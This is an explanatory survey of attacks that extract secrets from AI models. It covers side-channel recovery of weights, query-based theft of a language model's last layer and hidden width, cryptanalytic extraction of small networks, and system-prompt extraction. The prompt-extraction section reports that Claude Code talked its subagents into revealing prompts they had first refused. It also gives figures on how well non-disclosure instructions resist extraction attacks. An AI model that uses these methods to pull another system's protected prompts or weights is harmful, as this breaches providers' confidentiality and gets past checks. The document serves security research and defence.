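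The attack on Tensor Cores still required chosen inputs. The chip multiplies four weights by their inputs and adds the products before it writes the result to a register, so an attacker would have to guess all four weights together. The team avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. An attacker can do that in the first layer of an image network, where the inputs are pixels. A language model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, which the user can't set freely, so *Kraken* concludes that attacks with chosen inputs will not work on language models.

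### A language model at one metre

*Kraken* also includes the only published attempt to read a language model's weights from a distance. The attempt used an antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass, and targeted the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 running on a consumer graphics card.

The team gave the simulated attacker a lot of help by assuming it already knew the architecture and the first seven weights in a row, and needed to find only the eighth. The attacker also knew the range of weights in that layer, which left 5,106 possible values. The team collected two million traces by running 4,000 different inputs 500 times each. Averaging the 500 repeats reduces random noise by a factor of about 22, the square root of 500.

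The attack targeted one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. It ranked the correct value first in the first matrix, and fifth and twelfth in the other two. With 5,106 candidates, these rankings are strong evidence that the signal contains information about the weights. But the attack identified only one weight correctly, and it depended on knowing that weight's neighbours.

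*Kraken* describes exploitation from a distance as "not yet practical". The team sees the test as a step towards stealing adapters, small sets of added weights that would be a much smaller target than a whole model. Moving the antenna to 25 centimetres and removing the glass gave better results with half as many traces, so distance and obstacles make a large difference. An attacker who recovers one weight learns nothing about how the model answers or what it refuses.

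### Why depth makes the attack harder

The successes described above all come from the first or second layer. Most attacks in the 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues were similarly narrow, demonstrated on a single kernel of nine weights. Researchers often assumed that they could recover the rest of the network with more time and more traces.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, from November 2026, tests that assumption in simulation. The simulated attacker knows the architecture and receives a noiseless signal giving the exact number of bits set or flipped at every step of the running sum. No real attacker has these advantages, so if CPA performs poorly here, better equipment alone won't fix the problem.

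For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of attack on AES, the encryption standard that protects much of the world's data. Their main neural network was a small image classifier, and they later added two larger, well-known ones.

| Target | Layers | Size | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | 1 (as modelled) | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
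| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | Not recovered with 200,000 |

For the networks, these are the numbers needed to make an approximate copy that classifies pictures about as accurately as the original. An exact copy is harder still, and even 150,000 traces left errors in the weights of the eight-layer network.

The number of traces needed seems to depend much more on a model's depth than on its number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are nearly the same size, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers and needed more than ten times as many traces. Deeper layers within VGG-11 also needed more traces. An approximate recovery took 500 for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth, roughly doubling with each layer. The ResNet-18 attempt used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than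 $5,000, and failed at the second-to-last layer.

The first cause is rounding. In a perfect simulation, the attacker can pick the wrong weight only if it predicts the same signal as the right one in every trace. This rarely happens with a cipher, because ciphers scramble data so thoroughly that a nearly correct guess gives a completely different result. But in a neural network, a nearly correct weight gives a nearly correct product, and rounding can remove the difference.

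The networks in the study use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighboring values grows with their size, from about 0.00024 between 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.0078 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the input is 1 and the attacker is comparing 0.301 and 0.303 as guesses for the weight. If this is the first weight in the sum, the two results are easy to tell apart because the chip can store several numbers between them. But if the running sum is already 8, the exact totals are 8.301 and 8.303, and the chip rounds both to 8.3047, the nearest number it can store. All of the around 32 candidates between about 0.301 and 0.308 give that same total, so the attacker's predictions for them are identical.

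Running sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so rounding hides the difference between two close weights more often later in each row. The researchers compared each true weight with the closest neighbouring value. The two gave the same rounded total for about 25% of inputs at the first weight in a row and about 50% at the second, and the figure approached 100% late in the row. More traces help because a different input sometimes puts the two totals on either side of a rounding boundary.

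The second cause is that the data become less varied in deeper layers. CPA relies on the signal changing when the input changes, but a classifier should give the same answer for thousands of different cat photographs, so it discards differences between inputs and the numbers inside the network become more alike from layer to layer. Many networks also turn every negative number into zero, so some weights deep in the network are almost always multiplied by zero and leave hardly any trace in the signal.

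Realistic inputs reduce this problem. Ordinary photographs led to far fewer errors in the deep layers than random pixels, which many earlier attacks had used. Choosing the part of each picture where the numbers varied most also helped. The attack on VGG-11 succeeded with 40,000 traces only when it included this step.

The random weights in earlier experiments were also misleading, because without noise, the deep layers of trained networks are easier to read than those experiments suggested. In networks with random weights, the numbers either grew too large to store or shrank towards zero, and by the fourth or fifth layer the attacker got every weight wrong. The attack reached much further in the trained network.

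### What noise does to the attack

Adding a small amount of noise to the simulation multiplied the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network by about a hundred. An approximate copy took around 200,000 traces at a noise level of 4 (the standard deviation of the error, measured in bits) and 400,000 at a level of 8. At a level of 16, 800,000 traces were not enough.

Real noise appears to be far higher. The researchers estimated its level at 850 by simulating the *BarraCUDA* experiment and raising the noise until their results resembled the published ones. A 16-bit number can have at most 16 bits set, so the noise is more than 50 times the full range of the signal.

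At that level, with 12.24 million traces, the simulated attacker recovered 85.76% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76.39% of the second layer's. But it had the true values of all earlier weights when guessing each new one. A repeat of the test used a trained EfficientNet-B0 with realistic inputs, and the attacker had to rely on its own earlier guesses. Exact recovery fell to 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

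The noise level of 850 is an estimate from one laboratory setup, and a better setup would lower it. *Kraken* needs perhaps ten to a hundred times fewer traces than *BarraCUDA*, and the simulation did not include its techniques. But if the number of traces needed doubles with each layer, a hundredfold reduction would let an attacker recover only about seven more layers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* likewise concludes that gradual improvements in measurement are unlikely to make full recovery practical, and that attackers would need new methods.

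Noise also creates ambiguities that a perfect signal would resolve. When all the inputs to a layer are zero or positive, a weight and its negative predict almost the same signal pattern, with a correlation above 0.998. An attacker with a noise-free signal can still tell the two apart, but any real noise would hide the difference.

### Approximate and partial copies

A stolen model can work even if some of its bits are wrong, unlike an encryption key, which is useless if a single bit is wrong. The approximate copy of the eight-layer network matched the original's accuracy of 84.45% after 5,000 traces, while 30 times as many were not enough for an exact copy. The approximate copy was also as useful as the original for designing *adversarial examples*, pictures with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

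Earlier simulations by Horváth and colleagues, which added random errors to the weights of several networks, were less encouraging. MobileNet, a compact image network, stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if the correlation between the true and altered weights was at least 0.9994. The best published attacks did not reach that correlation.

The newer study is better evidence on this point because it simulates the attack itself. CPA's errors are less damaging than random ones. When rounding hides the difference between two guesses, the guesses are usually close in value, so choosing the wrong one changes little. Later steps also remove many errors. For example, if the correct and incorrect results are both negative, the network turns both into zero. In one test, the researchers changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount, and the running sum returned to its correct value within a few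 steps more than 80% of the time.

Partial copies can be useful too. An attacker can tell roughly where the recovery has failed, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. The researchers kept the recovered layers, reset the rest and trained the network on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

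This matters because an attacker can benefit even from an incomplete attack. However, the pictures came from the same collection the original was trained on, and an attacker without that data might do less well. The experiments also used networks that anyone can train from scratch on 50,000 pictures. Nobody has tested whether having the first few layers of a large language model would save much of the cost of training one. At realistic noise levels, the attacker couldn't reliably recover even the first layer.

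The most important gap in the pessimistic case is integer arithmetic, because the simulations used only floating-point numbers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* acknowledges that networks using integers may be easier to attack. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the first of the two causes would largely disappear. Laboratory results also suggest that integer weights are easier to recover. *BarraCUDA* needed about 300,000 traces on average for an 8-bit integer weight and up to 20 million for a 16-bit floating-point one, although the two tests used different boards.

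How much this gap matters depends on which number formats companies use to run their models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* excludes integers on the grounds that mainstream models tend to use 16-bit floating-point numbers. *Kraken* gives a range of 4 to 16 bits for models in use. Lower precision also saves memory and money, so the untested case may be common.

Even with integers, the data would become less varied with depth, and chips tend to combine several integer products in one instruction. In *BarraCUDA*, each step beyond the first layer involved four 8-bit weights, which gives 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, combinations to test. This is why the team recovered only one layer from the newer board. An attacker could wait for inputs that happen to be zero in the right places, but this would require many more traces.

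Other attacks may also make better use of the signal than CPA. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* cites a 2026 method by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic measurements only to find out whether individual neurons are active. The attacker then calculates the weights from the network's answers. It is easier to tell from a noisy signal whether a neuron is active than to read the exact value of a weight. The simulations don't measure the limits of attacks like this.

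### The distance to a frontier model

The largest network in these experiments has 11 million weights and 21 layers, and the attack on it failed even under perfect conditions. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and 96 transformer layers, and Google's PaLM has 540 billion weights and 118 layers. The leading labs generally keep the size of their current models secret. GPT-3 has about 18,000 times as many weights as VGG-11, the largest network that the noise-free attack copied, and 18 million times as many as *BarraCUDA* recovered from a real chip.

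At six minutes per weight, recovering GPT-3's weights would take about two million years of computing on one graphics card, or 200 years on 10,000 of them. Faster software could shorten this considerably, since the calculation for each weight is fairly simple. A harder problem is that deeper layers require more traces. This growth has been measured in image classifiers but not in transformers, where the rate could be quite different. A language model has to keep much more information about its input than a classifier does, which might help an attacker in the deeper layers.

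A data-centre GPU also contains many more processing units than a Jetson board, and Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would need several probes to cover a chip fully occupied by a large network. A frontier model is spread over many such chips. The probes have to sit very close to each chip, and *Kraken* notes that removing the heatsink from a powerful graphics card risks overheating it and shutting it down. Someone who could open a lab's servers and leave equipment attached for days would probably have easier ways to copy the weights, such as taking them from storage.

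The method therefore mainly threatens companies that sell devices containing small, secret networks. Even there, the published attacks stop after a layer or two. The companies can make the attack harder by *shuffling*, which randomizes the order of the multiplications so the attacker doesn't know which weight a signal belongs to, or by *masking*, which mixes random numbers into the calculation and removes them at the end. Both slow the device down. Metal shielding would protect against an antenna at a distance, according to *Kraken*, but does little against someone who owns the device and can open it. When Horvath and colleagues reported *BarraCUDA* to Nvidia, the company acknowledged the findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access.

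## What can queries reveal about a closed model's internals?

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only customer access to find the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models and extract the last layer of two of them. Extracting the two layers cost less than $20. No published attack has recovered more of a commercial model's internals through queries alone.

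### How the last layer leaks

A language model ends with a single matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a *hidden vector* *h*, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's *hidden dimension*, or width. The last layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits, *z*:

*z* = *Wh*

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. In Llama 65B, for example, *W* turns 8,192 numbers into 32,000 logits, so the logits can't all vary independently. Someone who knew *W* and a suitable 8,192 of the logits could calculate the other 23,808.

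A toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions makes the pattern visible. The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns:

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt A, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt B, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt C, *h* = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| frog | (−1, 3) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

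Prompt C's logits equal prompt A's minus prompt B's. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A's and B's logits, because every possible hidden vector is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). However many prompts the attacker sends, only two of the lists of logits are independent, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

The same lists reveal *W* up to a change of coordinates. In every column, the logit for "fish" is the sum of the logits for "cat" and "dog", just as the "fish" row of *W* is the sum of the other two rows. But the attacker can't find the original numbers in *W*. For any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*,

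(*WG*)(*G*<sup>−1</sup>*h*) = *Wh*

so a model with *WG* as its last layer, and with hidden vectors adjusted to match, would give identical answers. The attacker has something like a map that someone has turned and stretched. Towns on a straight road still lie on a straight road, but the compass directions and distances are gone.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much a set of vectors varies in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the variation drops sharply to almost nothing. They first tested this on six open models with known dimensions. Their estimate was correct or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 dimensions instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757.

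### The commercial models

Commercial services didn't show customers the full list of logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the logits, for only the five most likely tokens. It also offered a *logit bias* setting, which let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to block an unwanted word. The team could reconstruct the full list by combining the two features over many queries.

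OpenAI gave permission in advance and checked the results, and the team then deleted its data. These were the costs:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

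OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions but asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. For ada and babbage, the extracted weights had a typical error below 0.001 after the team aligned the coordinates. A random guess would have been off by about 0.02, judging by the open models. The team did not extract the other three layers, in order to protect the models. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 fits the cheaper of the two gpt-3.5-turbo versions.

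*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same leak and did publish a number. From nearly 6,000 outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed the true figure was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the count.

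Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so the team suggested a similar size for gpt-3.5-turbo. This estimate is much less certain than the estimate of width, because a model with many specialised sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token could have far more parameters in total.

### What the providers changed, and what still leaks

Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces before Carlini and colleagues published, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense in the paper is to reject requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, since combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A provider could also add noise to the scores or disguise the model's width. The team made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by padding its last layer with dummy dimensions.

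If a provider hides only the log-probabilities, a customer can still work them out by sending many queries with different biases and observing how the output changes. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that hiding them would raise the cost of mapping a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about $500 to $16,000. They thought OpenAI was relying on that expense for protection.

Access to scores has since become rarer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. However, *What do your logits know?* (April 2026) reported that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models show scores for the top 20 tokens. Either Google has reopened access or the two teams use different criteria for what counts as access.

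Even a list of a model's 20 most likely next tokens leaks some information about its input, though not about its weights. *What do your logits know?* reports that, in tests imitating interfaces that return such lists, the lists could often be used to predict facts about the input that the model had not been asked about, with better-than-chance accuracy.

The 2025 signature paper also describes how an attacker might learn more about the last layer. Nearly all modern models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the final multiplication. These vectors lie on a sphere, which *W* stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who found the exact ellipse would know how *W* stretches space, which the basic attack does not reveal.

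Finding the ellipse is practical only for small models. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the hidden dimension, and the computing time grows with its sixth power. Finlayson and colleagues found the ellipse for a model with a million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. At September 2025 prices, they estimated that the queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the calculation would also take thousands of years on the team's 64 processors.

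A service might instead show only the order of the tokens, without their scores. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that complete rankings still reveal the hidden dimension and an approximate version of the last layer. Tokens whose scores rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together, so an attacker with tens of thousands of rankings can estimate how the rows of *W* relate to each other.

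Returning only a short list of top-ranked tokens prevents an attacker from closely approximating the model's last layer. For Pythia 70M, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an attacker would need roughly the top 16,000 tokens, far more than a top-20 list provides, to get closer to the real layer than the last layer of a similar public model already is. But Finlayson and colleagues warn that letting customers ban individual tokens, which Carlini and colleagues had proposed as a replacement for logit bias, indirectly reveals the ranking.

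### Why one layer doesn't lead to the rest

The last layer is unusually exposed because customers see something close to its direct output. It is also linear, so doubling the hidden vector doubles the logits. An attacker who has *W* up to a change of coordinates can recover the hidden vector from the logits in those same coordinates. But the hidden vector is the output of the layers below, and the attacker doesn't know what went into those layers.

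The layers before the final one mix information from different tokens, rescale it and pass it through nonlinear functions, so counting independent directions doesn't reveal their weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer. In Llama 65B, that layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

### Extracting small networks completely

A separate line of research recovers whole networks, but only small ones, usually ReLU networks. It uses methods from cryptanalysis, in which an attacker chooses inputs to a cipher and works out the key from the outputs.

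A neuron that calculates max(0, 3*x* + 2*y* − 6) from inputs *x* and *y* switches on along the line 3*x* + 2*y* = 6. The slope of the network's output changes abruptly there, and an attacker who sees precise outputs can detect the change. Two points where this happens, called *critical points*, determine the line. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 3) give the ratio of this neuron's weights and bias, 3 : 2 : −6. The overall scale doesn't matter, since the next layer can compensate for it. The attacker must then work out which side of the line the neuron is active on. After doing this for every neuron in a layer, the attacker can move on to the next layer.

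*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method developed. Jagielski and colleagues made it work for a single hidden layer in 2019. By 2020, researchers could extract networks with three small hidden layers, but they had to try every combination of the neurons' active sides. A layer of 256 neurons has 2<sup>256</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. In 2024 another team found a way to test neurons individually and applied it to eight layers of that size.

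All these attacks needed exact output scores, which real services rarely provide. Newer attacks use only the final label, such as "cat" or "dog", and look for bends in the boundary between labels. In 2025, one of them recovered the four hidden layers of a network with 935,370 parameters.

These attacks also get harder as networks get deeper, because the attacker can't see which neuron produced a kink and may combine clues from different neurons by mistake. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem and recovered 95% of the weights in each layer of a network with eight hidden layers, where earlier methods had failed after the third. Their attack still needs exact scores. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenges the claim that the number of queries in label-only attacks stays manageable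 as networks grow. Some neurons almost never switch on or off, and the number of queries needed to observe a switch can grow exponentially with depth.

Numerical precision also limits these attacks. To find a kink, the attacker compares outputs for nearly identical inputs, and rounding can erase the difference. Most of these attacks therefore target networks that calculate with 64-bit numbers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* says such attacks do not apply to its own 16-bit image networks.

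Researchers are relaxing some of the other restrictions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to neurons that switch on smoothly, without a sharp kink. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports label-only attacks that run several orders of magnitude faster and also work on LeNet-5, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits that is tiny by modern standards.

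### Adding a side channel

Coqueret and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) avoid several of these problems by combining chosen inputs with electromagnetic measurements. They use the signal only to determine whether a neuron is in the same state for two different inputs.

With that answer, the attacker can find critical points for a chosen neuron without seeing any scores, and always knows which neuron they belong to. This reduces a deep network to a series of one-layer problems. The attacker doesn't need a second device to practise on, because the measurements fall into two groups.

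The larger of the team's two main targets had 1.7 million parameters, nearly twice the previous record for this kind of extraction, and the copy gave the same answer as the original 93.2% of the time. The other target, a shortened version of MobileNet, had only 5,234 parameters but contained types of layer that earlier cryptanalytic attacks couldn't handle. Its copy matched it 88.4% of the time. Over 95% of the adversarial images the team designed using the copies also fooled the originals.

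These results are more impressive than anything power analysis has achieved alone, and they show that a very coarse signal can be enough. However, the attacker must hold the device and know the architecture, and the network must use ReLU activations. The experiments used a microcontroller, and nobody has shown that the same signal is readable on a busy data-centre GPU.

### The first transformer blocks

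In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons the cryptanalytic methods didn't work on commercial language models. These models accept only tokens as input, use other activation functions, contain components such as attention that the attacks couldn't handle, are far larger, and return outputs with limited precision. Research in 2026 has begun to remove some of these obstacles, at least in the laboratory.

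A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention step and a small feed-forward network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studies the type of feed-forward network common in recent models, but on its own. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) extracted a complete block with just over a million parameters, using less than half a query per parameter. The extraction worked even when the block calculated with 16-bit numbers, with the copy's outputs differing from the original's by less than 1%.

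Zheng and colleagues tested under very favourable conditions. They built the block themselves and assumed that the attacker knows its architecture, can feed it any list of numbers and can read its raw output. A commercial service accepts tokens and returns text, sometimes with a few scores. With the same number of queries per parameter, extracting a model the size of GPT-3 would take between 46 and 82 billion queries, if the method worked on a full stack of blocks. Zheng and colleagues cite a separate attack from November 2026 that works on several layers, but only in small artificial models with extremely precise outputs.

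So precision and architecture look less like permanent barriers than they did in 2024. The restriction to tokens and the size of commercial models remain, and are probably more important obstacles.

### What this says about alignment

Knowing a model's width and last layer reveals almost nothing about how its developer made it safe. When a model refuses a request, the layers below the last one produce a hidden vector that makes an apology the most likely continuation. The last layer only converts that vector into scores for words. These attacks on commercial models don't reach the layers below it.

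A developer can even change what a model refuses without changing *W*, so a model that refuses and one that complies could have identical last layers. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues noted that if a model's logits change but still lie in the same space, an outsider can conclude that the developer either changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model without changing the last layer.

In practice, post-training often changes the last layer slightly. One test in the 2026 rankings paper checked whether a token ranking from the open model Olmo 3 8B could have come from its post-trained version. The top 2,481 tokens were enough to rule that out. The test shows that the two models have different weights, but not which requests either one refuses. It also requires the weights of the model being compared, which an outsider wouldn't have for a closed model.

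Someone who wants an unaligned copy of a model has little use for 0.4% of it, though complete extraction would be far more serious. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, but they didn't test whether knowing that layer makes other attacks easier. They also asked whether such extraction adds much to the threat from distillation, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

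Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak does more good than harm, since customers can use it to detect when a provider has quietly changed a model. That matters for safety testing because a test result applies only to the version tested. Rankings could also help investigators check whether weights posted online come from a particular closed model. A provider could support such checks by publishing moderately long rankings, which identify the model without exposing its last layer.

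## How easily can a system prompt be recovered?

An ordinary customer can usually get the gist of a system prompt by asking the model for it, but rarely the exact wording. The prompt is much more exposed than the weights because it is part of the model's input in every conversation, and a model can repeat or paraphrase its input. Hardware signals and response times also leak text, but most of that text belongs to users, and system prompts have been recovered this way only in a few controlled tests.

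### Asking the model

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) began by simply asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it showed them the 6,973-token text. Claude Code delegates some tasks to subagents, which have their own system prompts. The subagents refused at first to reveal theirs, but Claude Code persuaded them when the researchers told it to try.

The team then built an automated agent that questions a model and learns which of 28 conversational approaches work best on it. In January 2026 they ran it against 41 models, with up to 20 attempts on each. Twelve were closed models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another 23 were open-weight, and six were modified versions made by hobbyists and small groups.

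The paper reports recovering system prompts from all 41 models, 33 of them with a single request. Recovery took an average of 4.8 conversation turns for closed models, 2.4 for open-weight models and 1.3 for the modified versions. OpenAI's models were the most resistant, and GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns.

The 100% success rate depends on how the team defined success. A model had to give similar accounts of its instructions when the agent repeated a question and when it asked in different ways. Software turned each account into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. An average of 0.7 counted as success.

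By the team's own grading, only 2% of the recovered prompts were word-for-word copies, all from xAI's Grok. Another 29% contained detailed rules. The remaining 68% had little beyond the model's name and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

Some of the 41 models may also have had only a short hidden system prompt, or none at all. The team reached them through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, and companies that use a model this way normally write the system prompt themselves. A model without a hidden prompt can still describe how its training taught it to behave, and it will probably give much the same description each time.

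### Telling a true prompt from an invented one

Language models can easily make up a plausible system prompt. The most reliable way to check extracted text is to compare it with a known original, which researchers can do when they wrote the prompt themselves or the developer has published it.

Consistency between answers is a weaker check, because a model can keep repeating the same false account of itself. In tests where Zheng and colleagues knew the real prompt, consistency and accuracy rose together as a conversation went on, with a correlation of 0.94, but those models had a real prompt to reveal. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer when the agent asked who made them, and six never gave the right one, however it asked. The researchers attribute this to training data that contained outputs from other companies' models.

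The comparisons with real products are better evidence, and they show that the method recovers real prompts, some more completely than others. The agent's version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity to the text xAI had published. Its version of one Claude Code subagent's prompt scored 0.94 against text that others had extracted from the software package. The scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding tools with public source code. More sophisticated methods add surprisingly little. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, a plain request scored 0.80 and ten guided attempts scored 0.89.

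However, similarity scores can make an attack look more successful than it was. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that manages warehouse stock. One attack recovered its tools, decision steps and report format, and scored 85 out of 100. Another scored 83, though it recovered only an empty report form and a note asking for a product number.

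Measures of word overlap can be even worse. The same paper compares an instruction to open a user's calendar with a false version that tells the agent to *refuse* to open it. The false version would mislead anyone trying to learn the model's safety rules, but it scored 84 out of 100 on one standard measure because most of the words match.

Li and colleagues therefore also count how many of the prompt's important terms an attack recovers, such as tool names and limits on the model's behaviour. On this measure, the good reconstruction of the warehouse prompt scored 100% and the empty form scored 43%.

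### Agents and non-disclosure instructions

Agents are harder targets than chatbots. Their prompts are long and full of tool descriptions, and an outsider may see only the agent's clicks and typing. Li and colleagues tested six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared their own attack, ExtraHerO, with five older ones:

| Agent | Platform | ExtraHerO: similarity (out of 100) | ExtraHerO: key terms recovered | Best older attack: key terms recovered |
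|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82 | 77% | 0% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 83 | 33% | 7% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86 | 27% | 27% |
| SeeAct | Web | 78 | 4% | 0% |
| Agent-S | Desktop | 87 | 35% | 9% |
| UFO | Desktop | 79 | 17% | 3% |

Similarity is high for all six agents, but that mostly means the attacker learned what kind of agent each one was, which is obvious from using it. On five of them, ExtraHerO missed about two-thirds or more of the key terms.

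The researchers also measured the effect of adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt. They ran this test on a GPT-4o chatbot and not on the agents:

| Attack | Key terms, no instruction | Key terms, with instruction | Similarity, no instruction | Similarity, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 13.4% | 2.7% | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| RememberTheStart | 24.9% | 14.8% | 62.5 | 47.4 |
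| output2prompt | 1.1% | 1.8% | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| PRSA | 5.4% | 7.4% | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| T-GPS | 19.8% | 12.8% | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| ExtraHerO | 49.9% | 14.6% | 81.4 | 72.6 |

The instruction cut ExtraHerO's recovery of key terms by 71% but its similarity score by only 11%. Two of the weaker attacks, output2prompt and PRSA, did slightly better with the instruction in place. Both infer a prompt from the model's descriptions of itself, so the model may have had nothing to refuse. None of the six attacks was built to get around a defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

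Zheng and colleagues rate simple instructions less highly. They tried one on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and average similarity fell only from 0.72 to 0.68. Claude's prompt leaked very slightly more with the instruction. A much longer defence, which described known kinds of attack and how to respond, lowered the average to 0.59.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In both, a simple instruction not to disclose the prompt barely lowered the similarity between the recovered prompt and the original, and only Li and colleagues counted key terms. Such an instruction seems to protect the prompt's details better than its gist.

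### Programs on the same machine

Hardware leaks text when a chip behaves slightly differently for each word, for example by reading from a different place in memory or handling different numbers. A system prompt passes through the same chips as all other text, so it is exposed in principle, but most studies have tried to recover the user's question or the model's answer.

A language model produces its answer as a series of ID numbers, and the processor looks up each one in a table to find the matching piece of text. Each entry has its own place in memory, so a lookup's effect on the processor's cache depends on which entry is read. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) recorded these effects with a program that had no special privileges but ran on the same processor core as the lookups. Many words leave similar patterns, so the team sorted the patterns into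 64 groups and trained a language model to guess the text from the sequence of groups.

The targets were small open-weight models running on a laptop and a desktop computer. An AI judge rated 57% to 87% of the reconstructed answers in general conversations as equivalent to the originals, depending on the set-up, and 60% to 93% of the reconstructed medical answers. The judge was lenient and accepted a reconstruction in which "cyanobacteria and fungi" had replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome.

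The attack was less successful in a realistic setting. On OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers, the judge accepted 30% of reconstructed openings, about half the rate in the matching laboratory test. The attack reads only the model's output. A system prompt is part of the input, so it doesn't pass through this table.

Models that accept pictures also leak some information about them. Many newer models split a picture into an *m* × *n* grid of tiles and add a reduced view of the whole, which gives (*m* × *n*) + 1 pieces to process. A square picture might become five pieces and a tall one three. Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, found that square pictures took about 2.3 times as long to process as tall ones, so another program on the machine could tell the two shapes apart every time. With access to the processor's cache counters, the program could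 also distinguish dense images such as X-rays from sparse ones such as text documents, but it couldn't read the documents.

### Power use and radio emissions

An attacker with a probe doesn't need to run any code on the device. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, Alhalawani and colleagues measured emissions from the last layer, where the model calculates *z* = *Wh*. They trained their system on about 1,700 recordings for each of 50 medical and privacy-related words. It was then 97.2% accurate at identifying which of the 50 the model had just written.

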